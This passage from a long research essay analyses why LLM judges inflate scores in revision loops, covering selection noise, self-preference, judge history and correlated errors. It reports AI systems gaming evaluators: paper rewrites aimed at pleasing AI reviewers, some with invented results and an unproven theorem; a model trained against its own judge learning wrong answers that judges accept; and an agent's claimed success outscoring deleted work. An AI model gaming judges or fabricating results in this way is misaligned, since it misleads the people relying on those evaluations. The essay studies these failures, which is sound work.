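v² / (v² + s²)

For example, if v is 1 point and s is 2 points, a fifth of the recorded rise is real. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

### Applying the formula

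Xu and colleagues' translation experiment used an accept-if-better rule, and the human scores hardly changed, so it roughly meets the constant-quality condition. GPT-4's average score for its own translations rose by 6.4 points over ten rounds. For selection to explain the whole rise, s would have to be about 4.0 points (6.4/1.59). Gemini's rise of 8.2 points would require an s of about 5.2, and GPT-3.5's rise of 2.6 points would require about 1.6.

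These errors are large on a 25-point scale, but plausible. Each major error lowers the score by 5 points, so a judge that sometimes lists one major error too many or too few would have noise of roughly this size. Chance could in principle explain most of the rise in this experiment.

The formula needs two corrections. One is for the maximum score of 0, which means the scoring errors can't be exactly normal. GPT-3.5 started at −2.61 and had little room to rise, however noisy its scores were. The ceiling also makes it easy for a lucky score to become permanent, because the loop keeps a version with a perfect score and no revision can beat it. Suppose the judge misses every error in a translation one time in five. Over 11 independent scorings, 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%, of the translations would get a perfect score at least once.

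The other correction is for errors that are not independent. A judge that misreads a Yoruba phrase will probably misread it in every round, and an error that affects all the scores equally cannot change which version scores highest. If the errors on any two versions have a correlation of r, the expected rise is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.75 the rise is halved, and s would have to be about 8 points to explain GPT-4's scores, which is much harder to believe.

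The test in which models picked the best of several translations, without revising any, gives a rough check of the formula. With s = 1.7, the formula predicts that DeepSeekMoE's bias should grow by 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.5 points with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. The actual increases were 1.3, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.7. But fitting LLaMA2-7B would take an s of about 6, and Mixtral's bias fell at first, which the formula does not allow. Noise clearly differs between models, so none of these figures can substitute for GPT-4's.

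Scoring the final version again would help settle the matter. The average should fall back to where it started if the judge's errors vary from one scoring to the next, but the score will stay high if the judge overrates a particular wording every time.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested selection on a task with an exact measure of quality. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML, then revised the result seven times using its own scores and lists of errors. A program scored each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference that the model never saw.

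The judge was noisy even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Three scorings of the same output agreed exactly only 68.6% of the time. The judge also gave the same score to many versions that clearly differed in quality.

| Version chosen | Change from first output, 476 financial tables | Change from first output, 272 tables from varied documents |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight, according to the reference | +0.019 | +0.026 |
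| Highest judge score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Random version | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |

Revision produced better versions, but the judge mostly failed to pick them out. On the financial tables, its choices were no better than random. By the formula, almost none of the score gained by selection there was real.

Accepting a revision only if it scored higher by a set margin didn't solve the problem. No margin improved the financial tables, and the largest margins rejected every revision. A margin of 20 points out of 100 improved the other tables by 0.012, but Kim chose that margin after seeing the results. Some of the apparent damage may also reflect a difference in convention, because the judge often preferred a different HTML layout from the one in the reference.

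Selecting drafts with lucky scores cannot explain the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the annotators' in the essay experiment of Pan and colleagues, because each new draft replaced the last one whatever its score. Each round's score was therefore a single draw rather than the highest so far, and random errors would average out across essays. In the run about the choral speaking team, the average score twice fell from 8.6 to 8.0, which could not happen to a running maximum.

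### Whether better models solve the problem

If inflation comes mostly from ordinary judging errors, it should fade as models improve. The early experiments suggest that it does, since GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 and the largest LLaMA2 model's bias levelled off. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of whether models' responses pose risks to children, provides some newer support. It used leading models as judges and found no strong pattern of leniency toward responses from a judge's own model family.

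Other recent results go against the idea. The eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. Each judge ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked lowest. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, the quality of the answer can't explain the gap. But a judge with a mistaken medical belief would probably favour any answer that shared it, and the study lacked the control for this that Roytburg and colleagues used.

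Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by pairing answers that were nearly equally good. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include the judge's answers. Across 20 models, greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference and sometimes went with more of it. Two other models decided which answers were equal in quality, and their scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average when the judges compared answers on one quality at a time.

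The evaluator-quality baseline also changes how measured self-preference varies with model size. *Beyond the Surface* had reported much greater self-preference in the smallest Qwen model than in a larger one. Roytburg and colleagues, who reused its data, found that the excess for Qwen2.5 models on general requests rose with size, from −0.2 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.9 at 7 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The smallest model may simply have been a poor judge of answers in general.

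Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and successive MiniMax releases. Accuracy on LLMBar, which tests whether judges prefer answers that follow instructions, rose from 46.3% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% for the one with 4 billion. Further increases in size brought smaller and less consistent gains, and no MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it.

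These studies all concern how judges treat finished answers, and a judge can favour its own work without its scores rising from round to round. Kim's experiment is more relevant because it repeated the loop on 100 tables, with the same judge and five other models as writers. One writer whose first outputs were poor gained about 0.09 from revision, while another whose first outputs were already good lost about 0.06. Six writers, counting the original one, are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, better models will leave less for revision to improve, and the earned part of the rise will shrink. A more accurate judge would then reduce inflation only if its scores also stopped rising once the text stopped improving.

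## Is the inflation in the text or in what the judge is shown?

In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, two GPT-3.5 judges with the same weights and rubric scored the same essays. The online judge also had the earlier drafts, feedback and scores in its context, while the offline judge read each essay alone. The online judge's scores rose, but the offline judge's stayed close to the annotators'. If the revised essays themselves fooled GPT-3.5, they should have fooled the offline judge too, so the inflation seems to come from the history in the online judge's context.

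The translation experiment of Xu and colleagues suggests instead that the inflation is in the text. Their judges never saw an earlier draft, but the scores of all six models still inflated.

### Dividing the inflation

An offline judge makes it possible to split score inflation into two parts. Let J_on be the online judge's mean score and J_off the offline judge's. At round 0 there is no history, so the two judges read the same material and their scores differ only by chance. Inflation after t rounds is then

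I(t) = [(J_off(t) − J_off(0)) − (H(t) − H(0))] + [J_on(t) − J_off(t)]

The first bracket measures inflation in the text, which remains when the judge reads the text alone. The second measures the effect of the judge's context. In the invented example from the first section, people's mean rating rose by 0.2 points and inflation was 2.3 points. If an offline judge's score had risen by 0.4 points, 0.2 points of the inflation would have come from the text and 2.1 from the context.

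For GPT-3.5's essays, nearly all the inflation falls in the second bracket. In the translation loop, the judge read only the current version each round, so history cannot have contributed to the second bracket. Luck could have, because the accept-if-better rule favors versions that happen to score high, and a fresh score of the same version would not repeat that luck. Xu and colleagues did not rescore the final translations, so the split between text and luck is unknown. The text probably accounts for some of the inflation, since bias also rose in their paraphrasing test, which involved neither history nor selection.

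Each account makes a prediction for both experiments:

| Explanation | Essays: offline judge's scores | Translations: no history, accept-if-better |
|---|---|---|
| The loop exploits the judge's errors | Rise with the online judge's | Inflation |
| Fixed bonus for the model's own work | Jump at the first rewrite, then level off | Level bias but no inflation |
| Style that models favour | Rise, mostly at the first rewrite | Little inflation, since a model wrote the first version |
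| Real gains plus lucky selection | Rise only as far as people's ratings | Inflation |
| Visible history | Stay near people's ratings | No inflation |
| **Observed** | **Stayed near people's ratings** | **Inflation** |

A combination of real gains and lucky selection fits both columns, but it doesn't explain why the online judge's scores rose above the offline judge's in a loop that kept every revision. The history visible to the judge explains that gap but doesn't explain anything about the translations. The simplest reading is that the two experiments used the same name for different measurements.

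The difference in task may also matter. Both experiments used GPT-3.5, which handles English essays much better than Yoruba sentences. Unlike essay grading, judging a translation requires understanding an original text, and rewording could easily hide an error from a judge that barely understands it.

The essay settings in which the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds complicate the claim that the judge's history causes the inflation. The gap was significant only when the writer saw as many rounds as the judge. If the judge's history were enough, a judge that saw three earlier rounds should have inflated its scores whatever the writer saw. The writer's history can affect the score only through the text, so taken at face value, the results mean that the inflation required a text that fitted the conversation the judge was reading, though with 23 essays per setting this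 is little more than a hypothesis.

### The same answer with and without its history

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how seeing the original answer affects a judge's score. They had six judges score refined answers to 500 questions whose original answers had room for improvement. The judges scored each refined answer twice, once alone and once alongside the original.

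| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |

The differences average out to almost exactly zero. Ye and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller ones could be positive or negative. Showing the judge an earlier draft does not seem to raise scores much. However, this history covered only one refinement and left out the judge's own feedback and earlier scores, which the essay judge could see.

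### A low earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues studied how an earlier score affected eight judges, all models released in 2024 or 2025. They used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote the texts to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that turned out uniformly excellent or poor.

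The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- **No metadata:** the task, the text and the rubric.
- **Revision:** the same, plus a note that the text was a revision.
- **Revision with a score:** the same note, plus an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The text never changed, and the random score carried no information about it, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random. An independent judge should therefore have given the same average score in all three conditions. The researchers called each judge 100 times for every combination of text, condition and temperature, using four temperature settings. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score. The table compares the condition in which the judge was shown a score with the one in which it was shown no metadata.

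| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in share passing, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
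| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the change was tiny for two of them. Neither of the increases in the last column was distinguishable from chance. The effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05 on average, and was between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

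Of the 60 combinations of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 with no metadata, 50 moved down, and the average change over all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. So the extra room to fall for texts that started near the top of the scale doesn't explain the result.

The score shown to the judge may not explain the whole effect, because the condition that included it also added the attempt number. On one creative-writing task, chosen because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with a note calling the text a revision, and 4.36 with a score as well.

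Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested two changes to the prompt, using GPT-4.1 and a single summary. With the ordinary prompt, showing GPT-4.1 the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision data, and 0.63 points with an instruction to reason through each criterion first. The warning raised GPT-4.1's scores by about the same amount whether or not it was shown the earlier score.

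A warning did help on a different task. GPT-4.1 classified messages from a marketing system as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages, the researchers gave it a wrong label as the earlier verdict, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. The margin of error was about five percentage points, so the wrong label may still have had a small effect.

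### What an earlier score would do in a loop

When a revision loop shows the judge its own past scores, the earliest are usually low because the first draft is usually the weakest. If those scores pull later ones down, showing them would produce less inflation than hiding them. It would also keep some drafts below a pass mark they would otherwise reach, adding unnecessary rounds of revision.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested no earlier scores above 3.99, so their results don't cover high scores. They had in mind a system where a text that passes is never sent back for revision. The message-sorting task comes closest to testing the effect of a favourable verdict. All 219 messages were actually drifting or prohibited, so some of the false labels must have been the milder "compliant". But the published results combine mild and harsh labels, so they don't show whether a favourable verdict affects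 the judge as much as an unfavourable one.

A simple model shows what to expect if the pull works in both directions. Suppose the judge's score is a weighted average of the score it would give the text alone, J_off(t), and the last score it can see:

J_on(t) = (1 − w) J_off(t) + w J_on(t − 1)

Here w is the weight of the visible score. For the summary that GPT-4.1 scored with the ordinary prompt, w was 0.267, meaning that each extra point in the visible score raised the new score by 0.267 points. The visible scores averaged 2.475, and the text scored 4.245 without metadata. The formula therefore predicts a shift of 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245) = −0.47, close to the actual −0.43. It also predicts that a visible score of 5 would raise the new score by 0.20.

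One summary is weak evidence for a general rule, and the creative-writing task seems to contradict it. There, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score changed from mostly 5 to almost always 4 whether the visible score was 1.0 or 3.9, so any low score seemed to have the same effect. But this analysis covered only the first digit, so it would have missed a change from 4.5 to 4.2.

Suppose the weighted average is right, with w = 0.25, and a text improves and then gets worse:

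| Round | Score without history | Score with history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.94 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 6.23 |

The history keeps the score lower while the text improves and higher once the text declines. That resembles the last round of the essay experiment, where the annotators' scores fell and the online judge's did not. But averaging can't raise the score with history above the best score without it. The online judge's scores rose well above the offline judge's, so something else in the history must have pushed them up.

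### Text presented as the judge's own

One possible cause of the inflation is a sign, in what the judge is shown, that it wrote the text itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models rate identical text higher when the conversation presents it as their own earlier output. Simply telling the models who wrote the text had little effect in their experiments.

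Chae and colleagues did find an effect of a plain statement, in the experiment where judges rated selections of story elements. Averaged over the ten judges, selections labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model". Compared with unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap was a penalty for other models' work. The pattern varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores for work labelled as their own but did not reliably penalise work labelled as another model's, whereas GPT-5.5 showed only the penalty.

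The effect was smaller and less uniform for full-length research proposals, which the judges rated from 1 to 10. Relative to the "other" label, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the scores for novelty and excitement by slightly more, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Labels that name a model are harder to interpret than the bare labels "your own" and "another", because they mix the judge's favouritism towards its own work with the named model's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge texts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. Gemini judged its own work harshly even when the label was correct.

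None of this explains the essay result. The judge's prompt in that experiment presented the writer as a college student and called the text "my essay", so it attributed every draft to someone other than the judge. Ownership is more likely to matter in loops like Self-Refine, where one model has its drafts and its criticism in the same prompt. Even there, a fixed bonus for the model's own text would produce inflation only if a person wrote the first version and the label changed at the first rewrite.

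### Advice followed, and earlier opinions repeated

The essay judge's history included its own advice. Its prompt also stated that the student would improve the essay "according to your feedback", which implied that the next draft would be better before the judge had read it. A judge that can see its earlier advice can reward the writer for following it, which is easier to check than whether the essay is good.

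Pan and colleagues' published sample runs contain signs of this. In the run about the choral speaking team, the judge's feedback on the first rewrite called for "deeper reflection on the broader implications of the author's experience". Its feedback on the second rewrite used the same ten words to praise the essay for including that reflection. In the GPT-4 run, the judge credited "the addition of a personal anecdote", which it could call an addition only because it knew the earlier draft. An offline judge would have had to assess the reflection and the anecdote on their merits.

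*DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional design work, gives a cruder example. In one case, the researchers deleted the files an agent had produced but kept its own evidence of success. In another, they replaced the agent's preview with the unchanged original. The first judge gave both cases 5 out of 5. A replacement judge, which received only the outputs and independently collected facts about them, gave 0 and 1. These are only two cases, and the second judge had better information as well as less of the agent's account. Still, they show how much an agent's record of success can outweigh the work itself in a judge's score.

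Two facts count against this explanation of the essay scores. The judge saw at least one earlier round in all four settings, so it could always see whether the writer had followed its latest advice. Yet the gap was significant in only two settings. And in the choral-speaking run, the score for details rose in a round when the writer had ignored the request for details.

The other possible cause is that the judge stays consistent with its own earlier assessments, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts and a judge's prompt may contain several of those assessments. In the choral-speaking run, a sentence praising "the evolution of the author's understanding of leadership" appears word for word in four assessments in a row, and the score for conventions stayed at 9 from the first rewrite to the last. Such repetition would keep a high score high but, like the pull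 of an earlier score, it cannot easily explain the climb unless the judge also continues the upward trend. It might do so if its training data included many exchanges in which a teacher asks for changes, a student makes them and the mark goes up. This is conjecture, and the average score in this run fell twice.

People can be influenced in similar ways. *The Revision Bias* (2019), by Ximena Garcia-Rada and colleagues, reports eleven studies in which people preferred revised things even when the revisions had not objectively improved them. An abstract of an earlier version, in National Affairs' *department of duh*, describes an experiment in which observers rated business students' original résumés, falsely labelled as revisions, above revised résumés falsely labelled as originals.

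This matters for the essay experiment because the annotators saw one version at a time and the online judge saw several. Some of the gap between their scores may come from that difference. People who had read the same drafts and advice might also have given the later essays higher marks.

### One text, three histories

An experiment could separate these explanations by having the model score the final version of each essay three times, once with its true history, once with a false history and once with none. The false history would contain a weakened draft and feedback requesting the features that the final version has, so that the text appeared to have improved in a way it never did. The false history could also show high scores for some essays and low scores for others.

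| Source of the inflation | No history | True history | False history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | High | High | High |
| Apparent improvement or advice followed | Near people's ratings | High | High |
| Earlier scores | Near people's ratings | Pulled toward the visible scores | Pulled toward the visible scores, up or down |
| A fit between the text and its own conversation | Near people's ratings | High | Near people's ratings |

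Ye and colleagues compared showing the judge a true history with showing it no history, and Kapetanovic and colleagues compared a false score with no score. Neither experiment tested all three conditions on the same text or included people who saw the history.

The human half of the experiment needs separate groups of readers, since nobody can read an essay for the first time twice. With the 23 essays, three histories and ten readers for each combination, it would take 690 ratings. The model's own error is then the part of the history's effect that people don't share:

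[J(history) − J(none)] − [H(history) − H(none)]

If this difference is close to zero, the history influences people as much as it influences the model, and a judge that sees every version should not be compared with annotators who see one at a time. If the difference is large, the model is misreading a history that people read correctly, and removing the history from its prompt should remove the inflation this causes.

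## Does it matter whether the judge is the same model as the writer?

An obvious remedy for score inflation is to use a different model as the judge. Whether this works depends on what judges favour, which could be their own output, the output of their model family (models from one developer or built on one base model), or model-written text in general. Suppose a person writes a draft, a model revises it, and a new judge scores both versions. Each bias predicts a different result:

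| What judges favour | New judge from the writer's family | New judge from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Their own output | No inflation | No inflation |
| Their family's output | Inflation | No inflation |
| Model-written text in general | Inflation | Inflation |

Mistakes that models share would produce the same pattern as a general preference for model-written text. If a model also wrote the first draft, a constant bias would affect the draft and the revision equally, so it would add to level bias but not to inflation.

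Replacing the judge inside the loop is a different test, because the new judge's feedback also changes what the writer produces.

### Sixty papers rewritten for AI reviewers

Baumann and colleagues took 60 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and had a model rewrite each one in response to an AI review. In the prompt, they gave the review's score and told the model to aim for 10 out of 10. They tried four prompts, and in one they also asked for wording that would subtly bias an AI reviewer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, and both also acted as reviewers, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

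Across the 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, one rewrite raised the score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. This average includes rewrites that scored worse, so selecting lucky scores can't explain the increase. Scores also rose when Claude was the reviewer, so using a reviewer from a different model family than the rewriter did not remove the effect.

The GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude's, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, and without a Claude rewriter for comparison, nobody can tell whether the GPT reviewers favoured GPT's prose or just responded more strongly to any rewrite. Claude's smaller increase can't be explained by a lack of room at the top of the scale, since Claude had scored the original papers lower than GPT-5.1 had.

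The researchers argue that the edits were mostly cosmetic. The average rewrite removed 29 hedging words such as "may" and added 52, and it removed 23 emphatic words such as "robust" and added 34. The added hedges probably didn't raise the scores, because the AI reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave heavily hedged papers lower marks. The word counts are evidence that the style changed, but they don't establish that the new style raised the scores.

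The researchers also read five rewrites whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one rewrite had a new section reporting invented accuracy figures for an experiment, and another had a new theorem without a proof. A human reviewer might also have given extra credit for the invented figures, because a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't tell whether anyone ran the experiment.

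The rewritten papers were also more alike. The researchers converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. Average similarity rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The researchers see a risk that papers will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. But they did not compare these papers with ones rewritten without a review, and rewriting makes texts more alike even without feedback.

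Some of the 0.45 points may have been deserved, because the reviewers' instructions listed clarity among the criteria and the rewrites may have been clearer. Baumann and colleagues accept that models can improve readability, but object that these rewrites had no human oversight, added no new experiments and aimed to please the reviewer. Those are good reasons not to submit such a paper, but they don't rule out that the writing was clearer. Only AI reviewers scored the rewrites, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

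### Crossing writers with judges

Having every model judge every model's text can separate the three biases. Let y(i, j) be how favourably judge j treats text by writer i. Then

y(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much judges in general like writer i's text, and bⱼ is how generous judge j is to all the writers. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. If every model both writes and judges, γ is the average for models judging themselves minus the average for models judging others. A popular writer or a generous judge can't create a premium, because each model appears in both averages.

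In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) applied this formula to an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025). Five models each described products, scientific papers and films. The same five then chose between a model's description and a person's description of the same thing.

| Description of | Judge chose its own text over the person's | Judge chose another model's text over the person's | Own-model premium, percentage points |
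|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

None of the three premiums was statistically significant. The pooled premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test it, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large as the observed one. The test would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

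The preference for model-written text was far larger. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. If the same preference affects revision, replacing one model judge with another would remove very little of the inflation.

It is less clear whether judges favour text from other models in their own family. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only pair from one developer, and they showed no preference for each other's text. Żatuchin cites two other studies with more related models, in which judges favoured text from the same family by roughly 3 to 12 points. A bias of that size would matter for Baumann and colleagues' GPT reviewers.

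The reanalysis covers only models released by 2024, and its judges chose between two descriptions rather than scoring a draft. Żatuchin also discloses a commercial interest in a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

The same test gave a premium of 14.8 points in an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. A passage written by the judge makes the same claims the judge would make on its own, so a preference for its own passage looks the same as agreement with the content. An own-model premium may therefore be more likely when the judgement depends on the judge's knowledge, as in translation, than when two texts present the same facts in different words.

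Newer judges don't always prefer model-written text. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 wrote sections of scientific papers, and two judges, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark itself, compared them with sections by human experts. Both judges scored the experts higher under all four versions of the rubric. The experts' average lead was 2.1 points with GPT-5.6 as the judge and 1.8 with Muse Spark. The smaller lead could mean that Muse Spark slightly favors its own writing, or just that the two judges differ in how widely they spread their scores. On stories and encyclopedia articles, only Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of four judges, ranked the model above the experts.

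These results suggest that a detailed rubric and a capable judge can overcome the general preference for model-written text. The rubrics may have helped a great deal, though, because the researchers refined them over several rounds and compared them by how far they separated expert writing from model writing.

### Judges that favour other models' work

When Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on answers of nearly equal quality, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

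| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders of presentation. The average difference across all 20 judges works out at 1.7 points, close to Żatuchin's pooled premium. Individual models can therefore have large biases even when the average is small. Replacing LongCat as the judge of its own work would probably lower the scores, while replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 might raise them. The three DeepSeek models have the same developer and number of parameters, yet their biases differ widely, so a judge's model family alone isn't enough to predict how it will treat its own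 work.

Some of these differences may reflect a preference for a certain style rather than self-preference. The baseline is how often the judge chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own. Each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, so a style preference cancels out of the baseline, but it still affects the judge's choices about its own work. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them would appear to favour itself, even if it favoured all long answers equally. A fully crossed comparison could test this by checking whether other judges also favour LongCat's answers.

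It is also uncertain where a shared taste comes from. If judges prefer predictable text, as the perplexity explanation holds, the preference may come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which makes the model's own writing more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The model from each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

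Training made the models' stories more predictable. When measured with a model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were about 24% less. But when asked which of two stories was better, no trained model became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable one, although the data can't exclude a change of about five points for the most different pairs. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories. If larger models behave the same way, a shared preference for model-written text would have to come from something other than a learned preference for predictability.

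### Shared mistakes

Judges from different families may also fail to notice the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy, because two good models will often agree just by being right. Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.6 on questions with four options. If they erred independently, they would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3 = 0.41. If they actually agree with probability 0.6, then κ = (0.6 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.32.

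Goel and colleagues had nine model judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge passed more answers from models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and the share of answers passed averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The effect also appeared between models from different families, so the researchers conclude that using a separate judge is not enough if it is too similar to the writer.

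*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for independent guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. Upgrading both writer and judge could therefore leave fewer errors in the text but make the remaining ones harder for the judge to detect.

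Kim and colleagues also used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It also lowered the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit on questions the judge got wrong.

Both studies concern questions with right answers, so they support the idea that a new judge may miss the writer's factual errors, but they don't show that different models misjudge essays in the same way. Shared mistakes also begin as level bias, and they produce inflation only if revision moves the text toward those mistakes.

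### Answers learned against one judge

The best evidence that optimisation can find shared mistakes comes from training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes the experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned from its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. Other judges, which had taken no part in the training, then marked the wrong answers from before and after it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise, percentage points |
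|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 11.4 |

Even the strict panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. The table covers one training run, and the panel's average over three runs was 65%. On 117 questions, none of the three judges accepted the model's answer before training, but all three accepted a wrong answer afterward.

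Much of the effect still depended on the judge's model family. Acceptance rose by 20 to 25 points among the Qwen judges but by only 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma's acceptance rate started so high that it could not have risen much more, but Llama's could have. In this experiment, using a judge from another family would have made the inflation look smaller without removing the errors behind it.

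Training against another family's judge gave mixed results. When Llama was the judge, the gap between its pass rate and the model's true accuracy was 40 points after training, which the paper counts as a failure. However, the published rates imply that the gap was already about 33 points before training. If so, most of the 40 points were level bias and about 7 were inflation, compared with 23 for the model's own judge. But when a panel of all three families judged, the model learned to satisfy all three at once, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

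In one revision loop that involved no training, the gain did not carry over to another judge. *STRIVE* (2026) tested models on producing and judging answers with different degrees of plausibility. For closed-source models, a GPT judge gave its top grade to 28.3% of the outputs from a one-pass method and 74.8% of those from an iterative method. A Qwen judge gave its top grade to 51.7% and 48.7%. The Qwen judge's grades did show a large gain from iteration across all the models tested, but that judge had supplied the feedback for the open-source ones. Revision may therefore adapt a text to the judge that guides it, even when judges' preferences partly overlap.

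### Different weights or different information

A new judge may have different weights, different information or both. Xu and colleagues changed both when they used feedback from InstructScore, which could see the reference translation. These are the scores for GPT-4's translations of the sentence about the mice, where 0 is perfect:

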